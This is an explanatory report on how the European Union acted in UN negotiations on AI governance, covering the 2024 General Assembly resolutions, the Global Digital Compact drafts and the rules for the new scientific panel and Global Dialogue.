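# The European Union at the United Nations on AI: the Global Digital Compact, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

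## How the EU acts at the UN, and the 2024 General Assembly resolutions on AI

The 27 member states of the European Union (EU) make much of their economic and digital law together. Since 2023 the EU has taken part in negotiations at the United Nations (UN) over what the UN's 193 member states should do together about artificial intelligence (AI). EU governments want AI rules that start from the dignity and rights of individuals, which the EU calls a human-centric approach. They also want independent scientists to inform those rules, and the talks to be multistakeholder, meaning open to companies, researchers, engineers and civil society as well as governments. They have argued against new central bodies and funds.

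The main result so far is the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and AI that UN members adopted in September 2024. In it they decided to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), whose 40 experts assess existing research without prescribing policy, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly meeting of governments and other participants. Earlier in 2024, the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, adopted two resolutions on AI, one proposed by the United States and one by China. Such resolutions are recommendations that states can legally ignore, so much of the interest lies in which governments endorsed which wording.

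### Observer status and the making of an EU position

Only states can join the UN, so the EU sits in the General Assembly as an observer. Its predecessor, the European Economic Community, obtained that status in 1974. For decades the arrangement worked because the member state holding the EU's rotating presidency, itself a full UN member, spoke for the others. The Treaty of Lisbon then moved the job to permanent EU office-holders and delegations, who did not have a full member's rights in the Assembly.

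Resolution 65/276, the UN General Assembly's *Participation of the European Union in the work of the United Nations* (2011), set the terms of the EU's participation. EU representatives may now join the speakers' list among the major groups, take part in the Assembly's annual general debate, and circulate papers as official documents without going through a state. They may reply once per agenda item when another delegation attacks an EU position. They may also propose texts and amendments, but only orally, and an EU proposal comes to a vote only if a member state asks for one. The EU cannot vote, co-sponsor drafts or put forward candidates for office. The Assembly's stated reason is that it is an intergovernmental body, in which only states decide. It adopted the resolution by 180 votes to none, with two abstentions. The EU diplomat Serrano de Haro (2012), in *Participation of the European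 Union in the work of the United Nations*, called the terms a major breakthrough in a forum where national sovereignty still dominates.

The EU's right to speak covers positions that its 27 member states have agreed among themselves, which they do in Brussels as well as New York. The Council of the European Union, where the member governments meet, has a United Nations Working Party of national diplomats for this purpose. On 8 March 2023, the working party agreed the EU's opening submission on the Compact, the Council of the European Union's *European Union Contribution to the Global Digital Compact* (2023). The Council's secretariat sent it to delegations two days later, and it was to serve as the single submission for the whole EU.

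Different speakers deliver joint statements on behalf of the EU and its member states, depending on the occasion. In March 2026, the deputy head of the EU's delegation in New York delivered the European External Action Service's *EU Statement* (2026) on UN reform (the EEAS is the EU's diplomatic service). Nine neighbouring countries, including Ukraine and Armenia, aligned themselves with it. Joint statements often gain weight beyond the 27 member states this way. The delegation has no vote to explain, so Cyprus, which then held the presidency, delivered the EEAS's *EU Explanation of Vote* (2026) on a global health resolution that June.

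EU member states do not always act together at the UN. When the General Assembly adopted a text on cooperation with the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security grouping that includes China and Russia, Denmark spoke for only 26 member states, not including Hungary (EEAS, *EU Explanation of Vote*, 2025). Member states can also speak for themselves when the EU has a joint position. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) records general statements by both the EU and France on the same draft about nuclear weapons in the Middle East.

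Because of this division of labour, the EU itself appears in the UN's records on AI only through statements and submissions. Its member states sponsor resolutions and vote on them, so readers have to check all 27 countries to see whether the EU backed a resolution.

### Dates, 2023 to 2026

The sequence runs from the Secretary-General's expert group to the first Dialogue. The UN General Assembly set the rules for the last stages in resolution 79/325 (the 2025 resolution), the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

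- **October 2023.** Secretary-General António Guterres sets up the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), a group of 39 experts.
- **21 December 2023.** The Advisory Body issues its interim report.
- **21 March 2024.** The General Assembly adopts resolution 78/265, led by the United States.
- **1 July 2024.** The Assembly adopts resolution 78/311, led by China.
- **September 2024.** The Advisory Body publishes its final report. On 22 September UN members adopt the Compact as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future.
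- **24 December 2024.** The Assembly adopts resolution 79/239 on military AI.
- **26 August 2025.** The Assembly adopts the 2025 resolution, which establishes the Panel and the Dialogue and fixes their rules.
- **September 2025.** A high-level meeting in New York launches the Dialogue.
- **Early 2026.** The Assembly appoints the Panel's 40 members.
- **July 2026.** The first Dialogue takes place in Geneva, next to the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

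The second Dialogue is due in New York in 2027. The Assembly will review the Compact afterwards and may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

### The American resolution of March 2024

The United States submitted the draft of resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), on 11 March 2024. It was the Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, and it covers only civilian systems. It defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive systems that protect privacy and fully respect human rights and international law at every stage from design to decommissioning.

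Most of the operative part lists measures governments should encourage: testing for risks before deployment, channels for users to report faults and misuse, labels or watermarks on AI-generated content where feasible, human oversight of automated decisions, and some form of redress for people harmed by those decisions. States are to do this through their own laws and in line with their own priorities. In one firmer paragraph, the Assembly calls on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. The resolution creates no institution, but it includes a long list of measures for developing countries, covering financing, technical assistance and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms".

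When Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the American ambassador, introduced the text, she said that American diplomats had consulted more than 120 countries, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024). They meant the resolution to strengthen existing UN bodies, such as UNESCO and the Human Rights Council, and to build on agreements reached at the British-hosted safety summit at Bletchley and in the Group of Seven, the Group of 20 and the OECD. She added a reservation about technology transfer, the point that mattered most to poorer countries. Washington understood transfer on mutually agreed terms to mean transfer "on a voluntary basis".

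There is a serious argument for this preference for voluntary cooperation. Private companies build the most advanced systems and own much of the knowledge that others want, and a General Assembly vote cannot compel them to share it. The technology also changes faster than 193 governments can negotiate. All states can at least agree on common principles that each then applies through its own law, as they did when the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus.

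All 27 EU states sponsored the resolution. Nineteen were among the 55 countries on the original draft, and the other eight (Austria, Cyprus, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland and Portugal) joined before adoption, as did China. The two UN lists together name 123 different countries, including the United States, while DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) gives 123 besides the United States.

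Some articles describe the 2025 resolution, 79/325, as an American text with 123 co-sponsors. Both details fit resolution 78/265, so someone probably confused the two. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly, 79th session* (2025) confirms that the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote.

The EU made no statement of its own on the AI text at the March meeting. Belgium, which held the presidency, spoke for the EU that morning, but on racial discrimination. The EU's silence on the AI text is weak evidence of its view, since only the United States spoke on the resolution. Mexico tried to explain its position afterwards, but the Assembly's President ruled that the item had closed.

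The EU had nonetheless documented its support a week earlier by joining an American-led declaration, the EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), which names all 27 member states and then the EU. The declaration contains a small error in its reference to the United States and "54 co-sponsors". The total is 54 only if the EU is counted, and under the 2011 rules the EU cannot sponsor anything.

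### The Chinese resolution of July 2024

China's resolution, 78/311, concerns capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. China submitted it in June with 27 other countries, nearly all members of the G77, a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates together at the UN, often jointly with China. The Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) on 1 July, again without a vote.

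The preamble states the developing countries' claim most plainly: "Member States should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI. The Assembly noted with concern that the gap between countries was still widening. It encouraged richer states to share knowledge, train people and set up joint laboratories and training centres, and it called for developing countries to have real representation in the forums where governments discuss AI rules. It also supported a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation. China's representative, introducing the draft, said that developing countries had not been able to gain full access to AI or its benefits, according to the UN's press summary, *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*. *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution to enhance int'l cooperation on AI capacity-building* (2024), from the Chinese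 state news agency Xinhua, emphasises the principle that AI should be human-centred and benefit humanity.

The strongest version of the developing countries' case is about power as much as aid. A handful of countries have the chips, the data centres and the engineers. Most developing countries are not members of the Group of Seven or the OECD, where much of the early rule-making took place, and the UN is the one forum where their numbers count. But a say in the rules is of little use to a government that cannot test a model or train its own officials. The G77's position therefore links representation to resources, and to its members an offer of principles without money looks like an invitation to follow rules that others wrote.

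The adopted resolution recognises this case but provides little money. The Assembly "encourages" more financing, including through voluntary initiatives, and technology transfer is again on mutually agreed terms. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to report, within existing resources, on the difficulties developing countries face. One paragraph calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The phrase fits China's long-standing complaint about American export controls on advanced chips, but it does not oblige any government to lift them. The resolution mentions human rights several times but has no equivalent of the March resolution's paragraph on ending the use of AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

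No EU state sponsored the original draft of the Chinese resolution. All except Lithuania joined later, and UN General Assembly records list 143 sponsors in total. The timing is not strong evidence of reluctance, because the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom joined at the same stage. Fortune (2024) reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American and Chinese resolutions complementary, describing the American one as "more general" and the Chinese one as focused on capacity-building, and expressed appreciation for the American role.

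No joint EU statement or explanation of position on resolution 78/311 has been found. The UN's press summary includes China's introduction of the resolution but no EU remarks on AI, although an EU representative spoke at length the same day in a debate on preventing genocide. The EU's only known collective statement on the two civilian resolutions of 2024 is therefore an American declaration to which it put its name. Nearly all EU member states sponsored the resolutions, but this is weak evidence of what the EU itself wanted, because a government can sponsor a text it would have written quite differently.

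### Military AI, and the American turn of 2025

Both civilian resolutions and the 2025 resolution leave out military uses. The First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, handles those separately. In October 2024, 22 countries submitted a draft there that became resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024). They included the United States and ten EU members: Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Portugal. More EU members may have joined later, since states can add their names after a draft appears.

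In the opening lines of the resolution, the UN General Assembly affirms that international law, including the law of war and human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the draft encouraged states to work at every level on the dangers of an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the technology to armed groups. The resolution contains no ban, but it was the only one of the three AI resolutions that went to a vote. The committee approved it by 165 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and 6 abstentions. On 24 December the General Assembly adopted it by 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions and 27 members not voting.

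After the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, the EU submitted collective views under it. The *Joint EU Reply to UNGA Resolution 79/239* restates what it describes as the EU's long-standing position that any military use of AI must comply with international law, notably the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law.

On 6 November 2025, the First Committee approved a follow-up to the military resolution by 166 votes to 5. The United States, which had sponsored the 2024 text, voted against the follow-up, as did Russia (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

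The change extended well beyond weapons. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. In early 2026 the United States voted against appointing the Panel's members.

The US position changed less than the votes suggest. Thomas-Greenfield also wanted voluntary technology transfer, national laws and no new authority. The Trump administration dropped the belief that it is useful to write these positions into a UN text. It argues that elected governments answer to their citizens for AI policy while UN bodies do not, that common rules would slow the countries developing AI, and that a body in which every state has an equal say gives authoritarian governments influence over rules about speech and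 information. The last concern is hard to dismiss for anyone who, like the EU, wants human rights at the centre of AI governance. Whether it also applies to the scientific panel, which cannot prescribe policy, and the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting that cannot bind anyone, is less certain. In August 2025 no state, including the United States, had asked for a vote on creating them.

EU governments share the American dislike of a central authority over AI, but disagree with the United States over whether the UN should host common scientific work and regular talks at all. They disagree with the G77 and China over how much new funding and how many new institutions the UN needs for AI, and over how far the process should be intergovernmental, with only states negotiating and deciding.

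## What the EU sought in the Global Digital Compact and made of the Advisory Body's proposals

The Compact covers internet access, data and online safety as well as AI, and the EU began arguing over its contents a year before there was a draft. The President of the General Assembly appointed two ambassadors as co-facilitators to run the negotiation, consult the other governments and write the text. They came first from Sweden and Rwanda, then from Sweden and Zambia. The EU gave its position in a written contribution in March 2023, a list of seven priorities in February 2024 and remarks on the second revised draft in July 2024. Over that time, its main concern shifted from the content of AI rules to the number and kind of new UN bodies.

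### From the AI Act to the seven priorities

The AI chapter of the 2023 contribution has the title "Promote regulation of artificial intelligence", and much of it describes the EU's own AI Act, then still a proposal. As the Council of the European Union summarised it, the law would treat AI systems according to their risk:

- A few uses would be illegal. They included social scoring by public authorities, harmful subliminal manipulation and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places.
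- High-risk systems would need good data, documentation, human oversight, and high standards of accuracy and security.
- People dealing with chatbots, deepfakes or emotion recognition would have a right to know it.
- For low-risk systems, the EU would only encourage voluntary codes of conduct.

The EU expected the Compact to reflect its "human-centric and balanced approach". It offered the risk tiers as a model but did not ask other governments to copy them, and the chapter does not propose a new UN body. The EU was more specific about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. It expected the Compact to cover them, and wrote that human beings must make the decisions on lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable.

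Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, argued in an EEAS blog post, *Europe's contribution to the UN Global Digital Compact*, that some countries put the state's control over citizens at the centre of their digital policy, while others let private companies gather too much power. He presented the human-centric approach as an alternative to both.

On 12 February 2024 the EU's ambassador in New York, Stavros Lambrinidis, listed seven priorities for the Compact in a statement that eight other European countries joined. According to the EEAS, the priorities were human rights, connectivity and skills, sustainable development, protection from online harm, AI, an open internet, and the UN's value as a meeting place for governments and others. The list did not include autonomous weapons. On AI, Lambrinidis asked for regulation based on risk and human rights, and named the AI Act as an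 example. He also commended the Advisory Body for its "significant effort" in producing the interim report, praising the work more than any particular proposal.

### The dispute over new UN bodies

The co-facilitators published their first full text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact: zero draft* (2024), on 1 April. It drew on the Advisory Body's continuing work and proposed many more institutions and processes than the EU had asked for: a scientific panel, an annual dialogue, an AI fund, a digital office in the UN Secretariat, a human rights advisory service and a high-level review every two years.

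The EU responded in Geneva on 17 April, at a meeting of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, a UN body that follows up earlier agreements on the internet. In its statement, *Progress made in the implementation of and follow-up to the outcomes…* (2024), the EU asked what the AI proposals would add, whether they were feasible and what they would cost. It opposed new entities that "duplicate or erode existing ones". The scientific panel was the only proposed AI body it said it was open to discussing.

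By 1 July the EU's language was firmer. Lambrinidis told the other delegations that the EU could not support "centralized multilateral structures that marginalise the multi-stakeholder approach", according to the EEAS. States usually make the decisions in UN bodies, while other groups comment. Lambrinidis argued that governments rely on engineers, companies, researchers and civil society to understand digital technology, and that these groups have a real part only when governance is decentralised.

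It is less clear which proposal Lambrinidis had in mind. None of the AI bodies in the drafts would have had power to make binding rules. The closest match to his description was a group of government experts, which the co-facilitators had proposed in May but had already withdrawn. He also welcomed the softer wording on new bodies and said the EU was still studying the text, so his remarks were partly a warning about what the EU would refuse later.

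The EU did want one new service, and since February it had backed the plan for the UN human rights office to advise governments and companies on technology when asked. The service would involve no negotiations, so it was easier to reconcile with the EU's principle, but it would still need staff and money. The EU therefore objected to certain kinds of UN bodies and processes, and only partly because of cost.

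Other governments had similar doubts. Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), a machine-generated transcript of the meeting on 5 April, records the American delegate asking that existing UN bodies be supported and not duplicated. Uganda, speaking for the G77 and China, called the AI proposals a good basis but wanted new mechanisms only where they filled gaps, partly because the UN was short of money. The ambassador of Romania, an EU member, seemed less worried about new structures than about finding the right policies. The EU and the developing countries held fairly similar views on new bodies in general, but disagreed much more about data and money.

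The co-facilitators made their most far-reaching proposal on data in the May draft, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact: rev. 1* (2024). They proposed that governments begin work within the following year on a framework for international data governance, aiming for consensus by 2030 on principles and common standards for collecting, storing, using and transferring data. The G77 had called data governance a priority. Companies in a few countries hold much of the world's data, and a UN negotiation would give every government an equal voice in the rules.

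The EU already has strict data protection law, and in 2023 it promised to keep its "regulatory autonomy" in this area. Lambrinidis said in July that the EU "cannot support an intergovernmental framework in that critical space". He did not explain why, but a text that 193 governments can accept would probably be weaker than European law, and others could then cite it against the EU.

The co-facilitators backed away from talks among governments in two steps. In June they proposed a multistakeholder discussion at the Commission on Science and Technology for Development first, with the talks to follow. In July they dropped the talks and instead asked the Commission to set up a working group, and the adopted Compact kept this arrangement. The EU avoided a negotiation for the time being, but the working group may recommend common principles to the General Assembly, and governments agreed to continue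 the discussion at the UN.

### The AI fund

In the zero draft, the co-facilitators asked the Secretary-General to set up a global fund for AI and other new technologies. It would pay for data sets, computing power and training, with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025. Governments, companies and foundations would contribute voluntarily.

The Advisory Body made the fullest case for such a fund in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024). It found that none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country. This figure is a rough guide, since many such clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs. The Advisory Body thought it unrealistic to promise poorer countries the most advanced computing, which even rich countries struggle to obtain. It wanted to put "a floor under the AI divide" by sharing computing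 time, testing tools, data and models with those who otherwise lacked access. It compared this with climate policy, where costs fall unevenly and poorer countries need help to join a common effort.

Uganda had made a related argument in April. The Compact would commit every government to a long list of digital targets, which developing countries would struggle to meet without technology, training and other support. On this view, richer countries that want universal commitments should help to pay for them.

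Lambrinidis replied in July that the EU still did not understand the fund's "added-value" and that it would divert "already scarce financial resources from existing instruments". Government contributions would indeed come largely from the aid budgets that pay for current programmes, and the co-facilitators themselves listed other channels, including a UN development fund and the multilateral development banks. The objection is weaker for contributions from companies and foundations, whose money might not otherwise reach the UN. The reply also leaves out control. The EU decides how to spend its own development money, including through Global Gateway, its overseas infrastructure programme, and an independent fund would take some of those decisions away from it.

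The proposed $100 million fund would have been small compared with the EU's programme for digital networks within Europe, which has €2.1 billion over seven years, according to the 2023 contribution. A fund that size could hardly have reduced European aid, but it could not have bought much computing power either.

Some Europeans thought the EU had made the wrong choice. *In the web*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations think tank, recommends that the EU lead and help finance a global AI fund, because fragmented technology rules would weaken Europe's regulatory influence. It suggests taking the money from the digital part of Global Gateway. The proposal partly accepts the EU's point that a fund would divert money, but disputes that this would be a mistake.

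The co-facilitators removed the $100 million target in June and the fund itself in July. In the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), they only invited the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options". The EU had kept the fund out of the Compact, but the adopted text is slightly closer to what the developing countries wanted. The options must be voluntary, but the Secretary-General is to take account of the Advisory Body's recommendation for a fund, which keeps the discussion open.

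### The Panel and the Dialogue, draft by draft

The two AI bodies that survived changed considerably during the negotiations. In April the co-facilitators proposed a panel that would report every six months, give early warning of dangers, and help develop common definitions and methods for assessing AI. The annual dialogue would bring together experts from civil society, universities, companies and government AI safety institutes, with little of the usual UN diplomacy.

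In the May draft, the co-facilitators replaced the dialogue with an "International Contact Group on AI Governance", although some accounts say they dropped it. Government experts would meet in the group once a year, and other participants would contribute through events such as the AI for Good summit. AUDRi, a digital rights alliance, warned in its *update on negotiations for the global digital compact* that this would largely be limited to member states. The draft also widened the panel's subject to "AI and Emerging Technologies" and gave it the task of helping to develop measures against risks, but removed its fixed reporting schedule.

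On 26 June, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact: rev. 2* (2024) restored the dialogue, though in a form closer to the contact group. It would bring together member states, with "inputs" from others. The co-facilitators narrowed the panel to AI, required geographical balance and asked for annual reports. They also removed its work on definitions, assessment methods and risk reduction. Five days later, Lambrinidis still called it a panel on "AI and emerging technologies", its name in the previous draft.

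In the third revision, of 11 July, the dialogue involved "governments and all relevant stakeholders", much as the EU wanted. It would take place alongside existing UN meetings and was no longer described as "annual". The panel became explicitly independent and would "promote scientific understanding", again with no fixed schedule for reports. The adopted wording is almost the same.

These changes suited the EU because non-governmental participants were back in the Dialogue, and the Panel would draw on existing research networks without setting standards. But governments had agreed on little more than the existence of the two bodies. They left the rules to a further negotiation among governments, with consultations for everyone else. That negotiation produced the 2025 resolution.

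### The Advisory Body's seven recommendations

Guterres's office chose the Advisory Body's members from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The members came from 33 countries. Carme Artigas, one of the two co-chairs, had been Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI until the end of 2023. Like the other members, she served in a personal capacity, so her role and signature did not commit Spain or the EU.

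The experts worried most about who was missing from existing AI talks. They looked at seven initiatives outside the UN, including those of the OECD and the Group of Seven, and found that 118 countries took part in none of them. Seven countries took part in all, among them France, Germany and Italy.

They published their final report only days before the summit that adopted the Compact. By then the EU had already responded to several of the ideas in the drafts, and most of the outcomes were settled:

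1. **A scientific panel**, with an annual report, quarterly digests and special reports on new risks. The EU was open to a panel from April onwards, and governments created one in the Compact.
2. **A policy dialogue** twice a year, for governments and others. The EU did not address the dialogue directly in its April or July statements, but insisted on multistakeholder participation in general. Governments agreed to the Dialogue without fixing how often it would meet. At its first meeting in 2026, in the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU called it "a unique moment".
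3. **A standards exchange**, with a register of definitions and technical standards for AI. The EU did not discuss this in its April or July statements. The Compact contains only an appeal to standards organisations to work together.
4. **A capacity development network** linking training centres that would share expertise, data and computing power. The EU supported capacity-building but preferred existing programmes. Governments encouraged partnerships and the use of existing UN mechanisms, and did not create the network.
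5. **A global fund for AI.** The EU opposed it, and governments asked for financing options instead.
6. **A global AI data framework**, mainly about the origin, use and exchange of training data. The EU had rejected an intergovernmental framework for data in general, but had not commented on this narrower idea. The Compact has the working group on data governance.
7. **An AI office** in the UN Secretariat. The EU was wary of duplication, although in 2023 it had wanted the UN's technology envoy to improve coordination. Governments asked for a proposal for an office built on the envoy's, with a remit covering digital technology in general. It opened in 2025 as the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

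The experts did not recommend an international AI agency, which would have been much harder for the EU to accept, though they thought stronger monitoring and enforcement powers might become necessary if the risks grew. The scientific panel they recommended has no power to investigate abuses or verify compliance, although *UN wants to play a major role in setting up global AI governance*, Stieffatre's report for the Brussels news service Agence Europe, suggested that it might do both.

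Stieffatre quoted no reaction from the European Commission or the member states, and it is unclear whether they ever responded jointly to the final report. Their clearest known views are on the interim report and the Compact drafts. The praise of February 2024 does not establish support for all seven recommendations.

### What the EU asked for and what governments adopted

The co-facilitators put the July text under a silence procedure, in which a draft stands unless a government objects by a deadline. More than ten governments objected, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024), and cross-border data and military technology were among the sensitive subjects. At the summit on 22 September, Russia tried to add a paragraph against UN interference in countries' domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions,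 not to consider it. No EU country voted against that decision or abstained. The Assembly then adopted the Pact for the Future and the Compact without a vote.

The EU complained more about the drafting on human rights than on any other subject. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) gives one example. Under the April draft, governments would have requested a proposal for a human rights advisory service. In May's they would have supported the idea, and in June's they would only "take note" of the human rights office's efforts "within existing resources". Digital Watch also judged that the human rights wording grew vaguer between the first draft and the last. But in June the co-facilitators added commitments to human oversight of AI and to a free flow of information, which were not in the April draft.

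The table compares the EU's requests with the result. Many other governments took part, so a match does not prove that the EU caused it.

| Subject | What the EU asked for | What governments adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights language | A Compact based on human rights throughout, with AI rules that follow the level of risk | AI governance in full respect of human rights law and a "risk-based" approach, but no risk tiers or bans like those in the AI Act |
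| UN human rights office's advisory service | Stronger support for the service | Acknowledgement of the office's advisory work, using existing and voluntary resources |
| Data governance | No intergovernmental framework | A multistakeholder working group that reports to the General Assembly and may recommend principles |
| AI fund | No new fund | No fund, but a request for voluntary financing options that take the Advisory Body's proposal into account |
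| Internet Governance Forum, the UN's yearly multistakeholder meeting on the internet | Recognition as the key global platform for internet governance, with a role in following up the Compact | Recognition as the primary multistakeholder platform for discussing internet governance, and a role in follow-up |
| Military AI | Coverage of autonomous weapons, with human control over lethal force (2023) | A Compact limited to non-military matters; the Pact for the Future deals with autonomous weapons separately |

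## The scientific panel: the EU's case for independence and how it has been tested

The Compact left nearly every practical question about the Panel open, including who would choose its members. In November 2024 the President of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor Gómez and Maritza Chan, to serve as co-facilitators and work out the rules with the other governments, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). Spain is an EU member state, but the co-facilitators acted for the whole Assembly.

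### What European governments wanted

At a consultation on 19 February 2025, the EU made a joint statement and groups of its member states added their own. Sweden spoke for the five Nordic countries, including Iceland and Norway, which are outside the EU. The *Nordic Statement at the Intergovernmental consultations* (2025), from Sweden's Permanent Mission to the UN, asked for experts in law, ethics and social science as well as technology, a structure that would ensure the Panel's independence, and assessments about once a year. The Nordic countries did not want the Panel to make policy recommendations.

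Latvia spoke for the three Baltic states. Its Foreign Ministry's *Statement by Baltic States during 2nd consultation of the intergovernmental process* (2025) calls for both the Panel and the Dialogue to be multistakeholder, with companies and civil society alongside scientists. It also asks for particular attention to the use of AI to manipulate information and interfere in elections.

These requests conflict to some extent. The companies that build advanced AI employ many of the people who know the most about it. A Panel that includes them will understand the technology better, but will find it harder to show that it is independent of the industry.

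In 2025, though, governments argued mainly about how much influence they should have over the Panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the G77, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed that the Panel needed protection from large technology companies.

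The developing countries had good reasons for their position. An open call tends to favour well-known scientists, and governments can put forward people whom an international selection would overlook. Oweke adds that governments may ignore experts who work in complete isolation from them. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, so they have a stake in the findings. But the IPCC's reports take six to seven years, which is too slow for AI, and governments find it increasingly hard to agree on the summaries.

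### From a selection committee to the Secretary-General's list

The co-facilitators summarised the first talks in the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February. They described an open nomination process under a selection committee, with scientific merit and impartiality among the criteria. They did not say who would sit on the committee, so its independence would have depended on a later decision.

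Under the zero draft of 19 March, which had no selection committee, the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to run the Panel and the Assembly would elect 40 advisers, with equal numbers from each region. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) welcomed the small expert group but asked how the Panel would avoid contradicting the scientific panel of the EU's AI Office. The EU panel's 60 experts advise on enforcing the AI Act, whereas the UN Panel has no role in enforcing any law.

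Governments went through the zero draft five times, according to the calendar on the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* page. On 15 May the co-facilitators proposed a single Panel of 40 and an Independent Appointment Committee to choose it. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the Secretary-General would appoint ten members of the committee. Governments would nominate and elect the other ten through a "Plenary on AI", a new body under the Assembly that would meet twice a year and discuss the Panel's work. The revised draft revived the idea of a selection committee but also contained the kind of intergovernmental structure that the EU had resisted in the Compact.

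The co-facilitators dropped the committee and the plenary in the second revision of 4 June, the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025). The Secretary-General would now recommend 40 names and the Assembly would appoint them. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, considered this a "clear regression" towards control by states. Its *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) also reported that the G77 and China could not support the draft because they wanted more help for developing countries and a stronger role for governments.

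Later drafts tightened some safeguards. In June, candidates were only encouraged to disclose conflicts of interest, but the UN's third revision, three weeks later, made disclosure compulsory. On 17 July the co-facilitators circulated a fourth revision as the "final draft", with a letter giving governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). The Assembly adopted a different text on 26 August, so governments must have reopened the draft.

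The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The EU supported it but told the other governments that it was "not entirely satisfied with the final text". A comparison of the drafts suggests two likely reasons for its dissatisfaction.

The first is the wording on nominations. In the June drafts, the Secretary-General was to consider nominations from member states "and other nominations". The co-facilitators removed both references in the fourth revision. The adopted resolution again requires the Secretary-General to give "due consideration to nominations from Member States", but does not mention other nominations. This late change gave governments the nomination channel that richer countries had opposed.

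The second explanation concerns the Dialogue. The resolution provides for talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about AI governance, although the Nordic countries had asked for no negotiated outcomes. The last changes to the Dialogue probably helped the EU, since the July draft had provided for negotiations on a formal declaration. Both explanations are inferences, and the EU may have had other objections.

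### How the Panel works

The UN General Assembly set out the process in the 2025 resolution:

1. **Open call.** The Secretary-General publishes the selection criteria and invites candidates.
2. **Disclosure.** Candidates declare any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality. Those who join the Panel must keep their declarations up to date.
3. **Selection.** The Secretary-General recommends 40 people for their expertise, with a balance of regions, genders and disciplines, and gives due consideration to governments' nominations. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.
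4. **Appointment.** The Assembly appoints the members for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments or employers.
5. **Organisation.** The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and can set up working groups.
6. **Reports.** Each year the Panel summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can also publish thematic briefs, but it cannot cover military AI.
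7. **Contact with governments.** The co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue.

The Panel's most important protection is that governments do not approve its reports, so a government that dislikes a finding cannot hold up the summary or bargain over its wording, as it can in the IPCC. It also helps that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and that the limit on affiliations prevents one company or university from supplying a large group of members.

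Governments have most influence over who joins the Panel. They can nominate candidates, and they vote on the final list. The resolution does not require the Secretary-General to explain the choices, and no selection committee checks them. Governments can also reconsider the Panel's terms in 2027, which gives its members some reason to avoid offending governments.

Funding is another possible source of influence on the Panel. The UN provides staff and other support from existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations can add voluntary contributions. These must be made public, so outsiders can look for conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not bar or cap donations from AI companies. The Panel needs donors partly because the EU itself prefers to avoid new UN spending, which limits the money available from the regular budget.

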